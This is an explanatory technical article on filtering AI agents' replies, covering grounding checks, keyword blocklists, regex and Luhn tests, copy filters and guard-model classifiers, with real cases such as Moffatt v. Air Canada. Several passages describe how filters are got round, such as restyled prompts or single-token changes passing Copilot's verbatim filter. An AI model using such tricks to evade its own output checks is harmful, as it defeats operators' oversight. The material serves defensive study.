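# Filtering an AI agent's replies before the user sees them: blocked words, grounding checks and fallback replies

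## Where an output filter sits and what it decides

An output filter is software that checks a language model's reply before the user sees it. A company that uses a language model in a chat window cannot know in advance what any particular reply will contain. The filter can pass the reply on, edit it or replace it. Amazon and Google both sell such filters under the name "guardrails", a word that also covers checks on what the user types.

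Many applications that need a filter are agents, in which the language model calls tools, such as a search engine or a refund system, before it replies. An airline's customer-service agent is a good example, because airlines have complicated fare rules and customers spend money based on what they read about those rules.

### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a customer writes to the airline's agent that her grandmother has died and she has to fly tomorrow. She asks whether she can buy a full-price ticket now and claim the bereavement discount after the trip.

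The model can't reliably recall this airline's current rules from its training, so the application looks them up. It searches the airline's documents, finds a page on bereavement travel and adds the page's text to the model's input alongside the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the documents the search returns are the evidence. The method works only if the document store contains the correct information and the search can find it, according to *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, guidance that Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes for its cloud-computing customers.

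Next, the model calls a tool to look up the customer's booking, and the application adds the result to the input. (If the tool had issued a refund instead, no check on the later reply would reverse the payment.) The model then drafts a reply telling the customer that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that she can apply for one within 90 days of buying her ticket, even if she has already flown. But under the policy on the retrieved page, customers cannot make bereavement claims once the trip is over.

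The filter may run several checks on the draft reply. A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that trigger the filter. A guard model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that checks whether a text breaks a policy, the operator's rules for what replies may contain. A grounding check tests whether the evidence supports the statements in the reply. It can split the draft into claims, which are single factual statements, and check them one at a time. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives "Here is what I found" as an example of a sentence that needs no checking because it states no fact by itself.

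A grounding check tests whether a source text entails the claims in a draft reply, meaning that if the source is true, the claims must be true too. The bereavement page entails the claim that the airline offers reduced fares, but it contradicts the claim that the customer can apply after flying. So the filter blocks the draft and the customer receives a fallback reply in its place, perhaps a link to the page and an offer to connect her with an employee.

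A filter can check the complete reply before the customer sees any of it. Many chat products instead stream the reply, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing. The customer may then read an incorrect sentence before the filter has the full reply.

### Four verdicts

Written as a function, the filter is

*verdict* = F(*draft*, *question*, *evidence*, *policy*)

and the verdict is one of four: pass, edit, try again, or replace.

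Simple filters ignore some of the inputs, such as a blocklist, which needs only the draft and the list. An example in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* shows why a filter may need the user's question as well as the evidence. The evidence states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. A reply that London is the capital of Japan is relevant but ungrounded. A reply that London is the capital of the UK is true and grounded but doesn't answer the question, and a filter without access to the question would pass it. The AWS product therefore scores grounding and relevance separately.

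Commercial products differ in which verdicts they implement. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a procedure that returns a reply to the application unmodified if it passes every check, and otherwise either masks parts of it or substitutes a message the operator wrote beforehand. Masking is a narrow form of the "edit" verdict, in which the filter replaces a name or an e-mail address with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and leaves the rest alone. Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, the manual for that company's agent builder, lists three outcomes: a fixed text, a handover to another agent, or a new reply that a model generates from instructions. The last is close to "try again", in which the model writes a second draft, ideally guided by a note on what was wrong with the first. Trying again takes another model call and more waiting, and the second draft needs checking too, so an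 operator has to cap the number of attempts and have a replacement ready for when they run out.

A filter also needs a rule for when it returns no decision. The output check sold by the search company Algolia relies on a separate language model. If that model times out or hits a usage limit, the reply goes through unchecked, which engineers call failing open. This keeps the service running but leaves it without a filter during an outage. An operator with more to lose from a bad reply than from no reply might well choose to block unchecked replies instead.

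### Why not fix the model, or check the question?

Developers already train their models to refuse certain requests. The model then writes the refusal itself as part of the draft, and no second component checks the result. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list adversarial training among the defences at the training stage and output moderation among those at deployment. Filters complement training because, despite everything developers do to the model, the finished system can still produce undesirable content, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco.

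The airline has a more practical reason to use a filter. It probably rents its model from another company and can't retrain it. Developers also train models to refuse things that are bad nearly everywhere, such as help with weapons, whereas the airline is concerned with a refund rule that may change next month. The airline can attach and adjust a filter itself, and AWS's filter works with any text or image model. But AWS periodically updates the models inside its filters, and the updates apply automatically, so a filter may start behaving differently even if the operator never changes the settings. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

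An input filter runs before the model does, and typically blocks requests outside the application's purpose and attempts to get round its rules. Blocking a request at this stage is also cheaper. AWS, for example, doesn't charge for the model if the input check blocks the request, but does if the output check blocks the reply. An input filter could not have caught the error in the bereaved customer's case, because the question was fine and the error was in the answer. A grounding check can only run on the output, because it compares the reply with the evidence.

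### Two kinds of error

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false block stops an acceptable reply, and a false pass lets an unacceptable one through. Here is an invented day at the airline, with 10,000 replies of which 100 are unacceptable:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reply | 80 (correct) | 20 (false passes) | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 198 (false blocks) | 9,702 (correct) | 9,900 |
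| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

This filter catches four in five bad replies and blocks only 2% of the good ones. Even so, about seven in ten of the replies it blocks are good, because good replies are so much more common than bad ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here, since the filter is right 97.8% of the time and a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99% of the time. The airline needs separate counts of the bad replies the filter misses and the good replies it blocks, and needs to know what each kind of error costs.

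An operator can trade false passes against false blocks by moving the threshold, the score at which the filter switches from passing a reply to blocking it. For AWS's grounding check, the operator sets a minimum score between 0 and 0.99. If the minimum is 0.7, the filter treats any reply that scores lower as a hallucination (a statement the model made up) and blocks it. Raising the minimum reduces false passes but increases false blocks. AWS does not accept a minimum of 1, which would block everything. Many guard models instead score how likely a reply is to be a violation, so they block replies that score above the threshold. A threshold chosen for one checker may not suit another. The same reply can score differently on AWS's two versions of the check, and the company tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching.

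To fill in such a table for its own traffic, an operator can run the filter in shadow mode, where it records verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode. The recorded verdicts supply only the column totals. People still have to read a sample of the replies and decide which were acceptable, and the sample has to include replies that the filter passed, or they won't find any false passes.

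### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The grandmother and the 90 days come from a real case. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still submit a ticket for the reduced rate within 90 days of its issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the website, where the airline's policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a little over C$1,600 in total and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada representative pointed out the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

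Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not discuss filters,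 but checking replies before they go out would be an obvious way to take such care.

The chatbot in *Moffatt* almost certainly did not use generative AI, though people often cite the case as if it did. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that, according to an Air Canada spokesperson, the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence on how it worked. The case therefore shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answers, but not how often language models give them.

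In May 2026, a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google after the AI summary above its search results wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because it contained claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited, and rejected the defence that users should verify what they read (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, similarly holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (CMA, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026).

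Suppose a language model had written the reply Moffatt received. A blocklist would have passed it, because every word in it could also appear in a correct answer about bereavement fares. A general-purpose guard model would very likely have passed it too. François and colleagues list the thirteen categories that Llama Guard 3, a widely used family of guard models, covers by default. They include violent crimes, hate, privacy and defamation, and a wrong refund rule fits none of the thirteen well. The airline could have written its own policy against stating refund terms at all, but that would have blocked correct statements of the terms as well as this wrong one.

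A grounding check could well have caught the error if the application had retrieved the page that contradicted the reply, which was one click away from it. But the check only compares a reply with the retrieved documents, so it would have passed the claim if the search had returned an outdated document that still contained the 90-day offer.

### Forbidden, against policy, or unsupported

Behind the different products there are three questions that an operator can put to a draft, and they need different information to answer.

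A program can check a reply for forbidden content by comparing its text with a list. Google Cloud lets operators match whole words, any mention of a phrase, or regular expressions, which describe a pattern of characters, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card. This check should stop a draft that repeats another passenger's card number.

Whether a reply breaks a policy depends on what the text means, and often on the question it answers. A polite explanation of how to get the bereavement fare with a borrowed death certificate might contain no blocked words and no false statements. To catch it, a guard model or a person has to recognise that the reply helps with fraud.

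Neither a list of blocked words nor a policy on harmful content can determine whether the evidence supports a reply. A guard model might have recognised the accusation of fraud in the Munich summary as potentially defamatory, but only a check that compared the summary with the cited pages could have found that the accusation had no basis in them.

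## Blocking forbidden words and patterns

A keyword filter checks a draft reply for forbidden content. It normalises the text, splits it into words, looks for matches with the blocklist, and acts on any match.

Normalising means rewriting the text so that different ways of typing the same thing become identical. Computers store capital and small letters as different characters, so the filter converts everything to lower case. It also reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to single spaces. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can encode é as one character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on a screen but don't match in a search. Unicode also contains a second, wider set of Latin letters for use in Chinese and Japanese text. NFKC, one of the standard's conversion procedures, converts both kinds of variant to a single version. But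 it doesn't merge letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic a, so a filter that should treat those as equal needs its own table of lookalikes.

The filter has to normalise the blocklist in the same way, or an entry with a capital letter will never match. An operator can also normalise too much. Removing every space catches words typed with gaps between the letters, but it also turns "We can push it back to Friday" into a string that contains a swear word. A filter that masks words has to record where each normalised character came from, because it must edit the original text, not the normalised copy.

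Next, the filter splits the text into words. In English it can cut at spaces and punctuation, with a rule for hyphens and apostrophes. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so the filter must either use another program to guess where words begin and end or search for strings of characters, ignoring word boundaries.

Google Cloud's agent builder lets the operator apply each blocklist to the user's messages, the agent's replies, or both, and set a different response to a match for each list. An airline could use one list of swear words that triggers a fixed apology and another of legal terms that transfers the customer to an agent for complaints.

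### Whole words, substrings and regular expressions

The table below compares the agent builder's three matching methods on the same sentences. In this example, the airline doesn't want its agent to use the word "ass". Google describes "any mention" as matching content that contains the listed words and phrases, which is taken here to include letters inside a longer word (a substring match). The regular expression in the last column is `\bass(es)?\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word and `(es)?` makes the plural ending optional.

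| Draft reply | Whole words | Any mention | Regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an ass would pay for that seat. | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Only asses pay for that seat. | passes (false pass) | blocks | blocks |
| Your boarding pass is attached. | passes | blocks (false block) | passes |
| I'm sorry another customer called you an ass. | blocks (false block) | blocks (false block) | blocks (false block) |
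| People like you shouldn't be allowed to fly. | passes (false pass) | passes (false pass) | passes (false pass) |

Substring matching would make this agent almost useless, because the three blocked letters also occur in "passenger", "class" and "assistance". It handles the plural better, and would do better still in a language like German, which builds long compound words. The regular expression gets the first three rows right, but only because whoever wrote it thought of the plural. Each further variant has to be added to the pattern, and long patterns are easy to get wrong.

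No mode handles the last two rows correctly. The apology is a good reply that repeats an insult, and the last sentence is insulting but contains no rude words. To judge them correctly, a filter has to consider the whole sentence, as a classifier does.

### Thousands of terms in one pass

A program can check a reply for ten blocked words by searching it ten times. With 10,000 terms and a 2,000-character reply, this would mean going through about 20 million characters. Filters with long lists usually use the Aho-Corasick algorithm instead, which finds every term on the list in a single pass through the text. Aho and Corasick developed it at Bell Laboratories for searching library catalogues and published it in *Efficient String Matching* in 1975.

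The program first turns the list into a kind of map. Each point on the map, called a state, stands for the beginning of at least one term. If the list is *he*, *she*, *his* and *hers*, there are states for *h*, *he*, *her*, *hers*, *hi*, *his*, *s*, *sh* and *she*, plus a starting state for when nothing has matched yet. The program then reads the text one character at a time and moves between states. Here is what happens with the word "ushers":

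1. No term begins with *u*, so the program stays at the start.
2. The letters *s*, *h* and *e* take it to *s*, *sh* and then *she*. It reports *she*, and also *he*, because the map records that *she* ends in another term.
3. The next letter is *r*, and no term begins with *sher*. The program falls back to the longest ending of *she* that is itself the beginning of a term, which is *he*. From there, *r* leads to *her*.
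4. The final *s* leads to *hers*, which the program reports.

The program never rereads a letter, because it follows the fallback links instead of starting again. It works out these links when it builds the map. Building the map takes time proportional to the total length of all the terms, but the program only has to do it when the list changes. After that, the number of moves is always less than twice the number of characters in the text, however many terms are on the list. The 2,000-character reply therefore takes fewer than 4,000 moves. Aho and Corasick wrote the algorithm for a library search program, which became 5 to 10 times faster.

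On its own, the algorithm matches substrings. A filter in whole-word mode also has to check the characters on either side of each match, so it would discard all three matches in "ushers". Regular expressions need a different program, which is one reason to use plain terms wherever they are enough.

### Card numbers and the Luhn test

A regular expression for sixteen digits, with optional spaces or hyphens between them, will find most payment card numbers. It will also find every other sixteen-digit number, such as the travel voucher codes that may well appear in an airline's replies.

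A checksum helps the filter tell card numbers from other numbers. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the card issuer calculates from the other digits by a method that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised in the 1950s. To check a number, the filter works from right to left and doubles every second digit, starting with the second-to-last. If doubling gives a number above 9, the filter subtracts 9. It then adds the results to the digits it didn't double, and the number passes the Luhn test if the total is a multiple of 10.

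One example is 5555 5555 5555 4444, a test number that payment companies publish and that belongs to nobody. The digits to double are the first and third in each group of four. Doubling 5 gives 10, and subtracting 9 leaves 1, so each group of 5555 becomes 1, 5, 1, 5 and adds up to 12. The group 4444 becomes 8, 4, 8, 4 and adds up to 24. The total is 12 + 12 + 12 + 24 = 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

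Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes the test, so it clears nine in ten of the random sixteen-digit numbers that the pattern alone would have caught. If the airline's replies quote 1,000 voucher codes a day, and the codes are effectively random, about 100 of them will still look like card numbers. The operator could reduce that number by also requiring the first digits to match a known card issuer. A card number with one wrong digit always fails the test, so the filter lets it through, but this hardly matters because nobody can pay with it.

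The Luhn test doesn't show whose card a number belongs to, so a filter that uses it will treat a customer's own number, read back to her for confirmation, the same as a stranger's. Masking all but the last four digits is therefore often better than blocking the reply.

### Copied passages

An operator may also want to block replies that copy long passages from other people's work. Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, sometimes suggests code identical to code in a public project, whose licence may restrict its use. In June 2022 GitHub gave users an option to block any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matches public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

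The current version compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. GitHub says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match. Users who don't want to block matches can instead see a link to the original code and its licence, then decide whether to credit the author or delete the code. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so the filter can also miss recent code.

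Copilot also has a coding agent, which works on a task by itself in the background. Even if a customer has chosen to block matches, the filter lets the agent's matching code through and only highlights it in the session log, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains. A company that relies on the block setting therefore also has to read the agent's logs.

Even where blocking works as designed, it only stops exact copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested Copilot's filter on the famous fast inverse square root function from the video game Quake. When they gave Copilot the beginning of the original code, it stopped before completing the function. When they made superficial changes to the prompt's style, it produced the whole function in the altered style. Copilot's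 output also got past the filter without such changes when the prompt was text that occurs many times on the internet, because Copilot reproduced the continuation with small mistakes or a few changes to capitals or spacing.

GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter one to study. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a sequence of ten tokens that appears in the training data. If so, the filter blocks the token and the model picks another. The researchers preferred this to rejecting finished replies and asking for new ones, because a model that gives a memorised passage a high enough probability may write it again.

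Checking every token against hundreds of gigabytes of training text would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the program uses it to calculate several positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look a sequence up, the program calculates its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is definitely not stored. If they are all 1, it probably is, though other sequences may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter can therefore block a sequence that was never stored, but it never misses a stored one. For a training set of 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes when it stored only the sequences that recur in the set, and 40.5 gigabytes when it stored every sequence.

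With the filter on, the GPT-Neo models tested, which had up to 6 billion parameters, could not reproduce any stored sequence, and their output became less similar to the training text. But in many cases a person would still have called it a copy. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the original text. Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter.

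The researchers also counted near copies. They used BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. With no filter, they found up to twice as many copied passages this way as when they counted only exact copies. They warn that the cut-off is rough and may include passages that no person would call copied and miss some that are. Checking for sequences shorter than ten tokens would catch more near copies but also block ordinary phrases that thousands of people have written independently.

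These results are from 2022, and Copilot and its underlying models have changed a great deal since. But the limitation comes from exact matching, and more capable models are, if anything, better at rephrasing what they have memorised.

### Choosing the terms

Most blocklists begin with someone typing in the words they can think of. A more systematic method is to collect texts that people have already labelled safe or unsafe and measure which words distinguish them. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, do this for the Educational Guardrail System, a set of filters for chatbots that teach children and teenagers. They give each word a score:

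*score* = [(*a* + 1) / (*b* + 1)] ÷ [(*c* + 1) / (*d* + 1)]

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of unsafe texts with and without the word, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for safe texts. Without the added 1s, the score would be the odds ratio, a standard measure in statistics. A score of 1 means the word is no more typical of unsafe texts than of safe ones.

Suppose there are 10,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe texts. A word that occurs in 300 unsafe texts and 2 safe ones scores (301 / 9,701) ÷ (3 / 9,999), or about 103. A word that occurs in 300 unsafe texts and 150 safe ones scores (301 / 9,701) ÷ (151 / 9,851), or about 2. Adding 1 to each count, which statisticians call smoothing, matters for rare words. A word that occurs in one unsafe text and no safe ones scores about 2 with smoothing, but without it the score would be infinite and the word would go to the top of the list.

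Real traffic is rarely half unsafe, so even a word with a score of 103 can produce a large share of false blocks. Suppose only one text in a hundred is unsafe. Out of 10,000 texts, the high-scoring word will then appear in about 3 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2 of the 9,900 safe ones, so two in five blocks will be false. The other word will appear in the same number of unsafe texts but in nearly 150 safe ones. Each word misses 97% of the unsafe texts, so lists have to be long.

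Fei and colleagues ranked about 20,000 candidate terms by score and tried blocking on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5%, or roughly 1,000 terms, gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. Experts then removed some of these terms and added others that the ranking had missed, partly based on feedback from live use. The resulting list has 350 "severe" terms that the system screens for immediately. The remaining candidates count as "moderate", and the system uses them only after a classifier has analyzed the context.

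The experts removed or gave less weight to some phrases with high scores. "Commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" are typical of unsafe texts, but students also use them in lessons on law, citizenship and health. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks about the difference between free speech and hate speech. The statistics alone gave "hate speech" a high score despite such uses, perhaps because the safe texts contained too few questions like this one.

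The Educational Guardrail System applies its word list to users' questions and checks the replies with a classifier. An operator could use the same formula to build a list for replies, but would need labelled replies, since a model's replies use different words from teenagers' questions. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain self-harm methods is likely to use the phrase "self-harm methods". It is also unclear how much the 350 terms contribute. Fei and colleagues tested question screening only with the list and the classifier together, and less than 1% of the list overlaps with the keywords in their test sets, so the good results they report are probably due almost entirely to the classifiers.

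China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, recommends much longer lists. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published an English translation. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), describes a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 terms that the provider updates at least once a week. The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or age, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500 terms, so providers can choose which risks the other 7,500 cover.

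The figures come from an appendix on preparing safety assessments, which the standard labels "for reference". The whole standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the letter T in its number indicates, but it supports the official registration of public AI services, so providers have good reason to follow it. The main text requires providers to use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal content in what users type. It requires an output filter only when the model runs on the user's own device. The device must then review generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries", keep logs, and update the library regularly when it is online.

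The Shanghai researchers started with twice the standard's minimum number of terms but kept a list less than a fiftieth as long for immediate blocking, because matching against the full set produced too many false blocks. The standard sets minimum sizes for the keyword library but doesn't limit how often it may block acceptable text. It says a model should refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless test questions, including ones about Chinese history, beliefs and customs. But this tests only the model's own refusals, so a model could pass even if a crude keyword filter then blocked many of its answers.

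### Innocent words and missed meanings

Filters that mistakenly block innocent words have been a known problem since the early days of the consumer internet. When AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up program rejected obscenities, including those inside longer words. People in the Lincolnshire town of Scunthorpe could not open accounts because the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscenity. According to the online newsletter Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that the town was now called "Sconthorpe" for sign-in purposes, and a spokeswoman confirmed to the local newspaper that AOL had renamed it. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

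The post *Taboo toponymy* on the linguistics blog Language Log distinguishes searching for whole words from searching for substrings, and calls substring searches "much more dangerously" prone to such false matches. Whole-word matching would not have blocked "Scunthorpe". Another remedy is an allowlist of innocent words for the filter to skip, but someone has to anticipate those words or add them after complaints. Neither method helps people whose name is itself a listed word, such as Dick.

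Filters that edit text can cause stranger errors than filters that block it. In 2001, Yahoo's email service replaced certain programming terms to stop malicious code. One rule changed "eval" to "review" even inside other words, so "medieval" became "medireview" in users' messages.

Word boundaries don't help when a harmless sentence actually contains the forbidden word. For example, the apology in the table above quotes the insult it is apologizing for. Negation causes the same problem. An airline worried about fraud might block replies containing "your password" to stop the agent from asking customers for their passwords, but this would also block "We will never ask for your password." Blocking a longer phrase such as "tell me your password" would let that sentence through but miss "I'll need your password to continue."

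Lists also work badly across languages. A list of English terms will miss the same content in Spanish, and it may block harmless text in other languages. The English verb "die" could reasonably be on a list of violent words, but it is also a German word for "the", so even whole-word matching would block nearly every German reply. In Chinese, a character can be both a name and a common noun. In July 2011, after rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, a block on the surname Jiang in Chinese web searches also blocked searches for rivers, including the Yangtze, because the character also means "river".

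A list also stops only the wording that its writers foresaw. A model can phrase the same forbidden advice in many ways, and Ippolito and colleagues found that it can produce one that passes the filter even when nobody is trying to evade it. New slang also appears faster than most operators revise their lists. Fei and colleagues report that their own question screening is weak against new expressions, other languages and deliberately disguised wording, even though it includes a classifier.

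### "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza caused it too.

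The cause was a fixed filter on ChatGPT's output, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was in the chat product, not the model. 404 Media also found that the chat ended when the prompt contained the name only in reverse and asked ChatGPT to read it backwards. That fits a filter that checks the reply, where the name would have been spelled normally.

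OpenAI's reasons for blocking these particular names are less certain. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually been a whistleblower. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended that April when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, of claiming to know the reason when he was speculating like everybody else. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were on a filter that went back to the agreement with Hood. The evidence for that is good for Hood but circumstantial for the others.

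OpenAI explained only the David Mayer error, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that by 3 December ChatGPT could write that name again, while the other names still produced the error.

Blocking a name is an imprecise way to stop false statements about a person. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about him, but also from telling the true one. It would not have stopped a false claim that referred to him only as "the mayor". A fixed list also lets outsiders interfere. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could probably keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including one of the blocked names.

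OpenAI could have written a narrower rule, such as one that blocked Hood's name only when words like "bribery" or "prison" appeared nearby. That rule would let the class list through, but it would also let through an invented accusation of some other crime, and it would still block a correct account of how Hood helped expose a bribery scandal.

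## Judging a reply with a classifier

A classifier judges a sentence as a whole, unlike a word list. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples so that it can estimate which label fits a new text.

A guard model takes up to three inputs: the policy, the user's question and the reply. Some guard models return a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and others return a score. The score starts as a raw number *z*, called a logit, which can be negative or positive. A standard formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

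*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The filter blocks the reply if *p* is above the threshold. Guard models that answer in words also produce scores, because a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A filter with access to those probabilities can compare the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold instead of relying on the model's written answer.

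The guard model needs the question because the same reply can be fine in one conversation and not in another. Suppose the airline's agent replies, "Yes, that's fine. Just upload a photo of it with the form." This is helpful if the customer asked whether she could send her grandmother's death certificate online, but it helps with fraud if she asked about using her neighbour's grandmother's certificate. A refusal is usually acceptable however bad the question was. One labelling rule in *CourtGuard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the question is harmful and the reply goes along with it.

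### A small encoder with fixed categories

The smallest guard models are encoders, networks that turn a text into numbers representing its meaning but don't write anything. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, present an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. It checks a reply in four steps:

1. A program writes out the possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", with a marker before each one, and adds the reply, with or without the question.
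2. The encoder processes all of this in one pass. Every token can influence every other, so the numbers at each marker come to represent how well that label fits this particular reply.
3. A small second network turns the numbers at each marker into a logit.
4. If only one label can be right, the highest logit wins. If several can, as with the model's 14 categories of harm, every label that scores at least 0.5 counts.

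Fixed rules then combine the answers. A refusal always counts as safe. Any other reply counts as unsafe if the model labels it unsafe or finds any category of harm in it. Adding the harm categories to the safe-or-unsafe label raised the F1 score by 2.1 points on one of four sets of test replies and lowered it slightly on the other three, so the average stayed the same.

The main advantage of a small classifier is speed. On the same graphics processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to check a text of 64 tokens, and Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, took 426. At 1,024 tokens the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard spends most of its time generating its verdict token by token. An operator can also run several small models at once. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's filter does this, so the wait is never longer than the slowest detector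 takes.

GLiGuard's average F1 score on the four sets of replies was 82.7%, against 84.1% for Qwen3Guard and 70.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The Llama Guard 4 scores match those in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) to the decimal, so they may have been copied from it. The comparison is therefore rough, because the two teams may not have run or scored the tests in the same way.

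GLiGuard did worst on XSTest, a collection built around harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.3% against Qwen3Guard's 92.1%. Zaratiana and colleagues list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still have to fix. A small encoder can evidently have some of the same weakness as a word list. GLiGuard is also tied to the labels it was trained on. An operator can switch those labels on and off, but the team hasn't yet tested how well the model handles a wider range of other labels, such as one for promising refunds.

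### A language model trained as a guard

Meta introduced a different design with the first Llama Guard in 2023. Meta took an instruction-following language model and trained it further to classify questions and replies under a list of risks. That first version is now mainly of historical interest, but most current guard models use the same design.

Qwen3Guard comes from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its input contains a description of the task, the policy, the conversation and the format for the answer. For a reply, it writes a safety label, a category of harm and a line stating whether the reply is a refusal. An ordinary program then extracts the labels with a regular expression, as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes. (Another version labels each token while the reply is still incomplete.)

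The Qwen Team trained the guard model on 1.19 million examples. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe replies, so the team generated them with a model that had no safety training. It also paired unsafe questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the guard model from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger. Larger Qwen models labelled most of the data by vote, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

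Qwen3Guard has a third safety label, "controversial", for texts that some operators would block and others wouldn't. To find such texts, the team trained a strict and a lenient model on different proportions of safe examples, then gave the label to every text on which the two disagreed. An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

The team compared average F1 scores on seven sets of replies. Llama Guard 4 scored 67.5%, lower than the older Llama Guard 3 at 70.7%. Qwen3Guard scored 83.7% with 4 billion parameters and 82.0% with 0.6 billion, so size made little difference. These averages overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, because the team used whichever mode did better on each set. The Llama Guard models also follow Meta's definitions of harm, so they probably lost points where the test labels used different ones.

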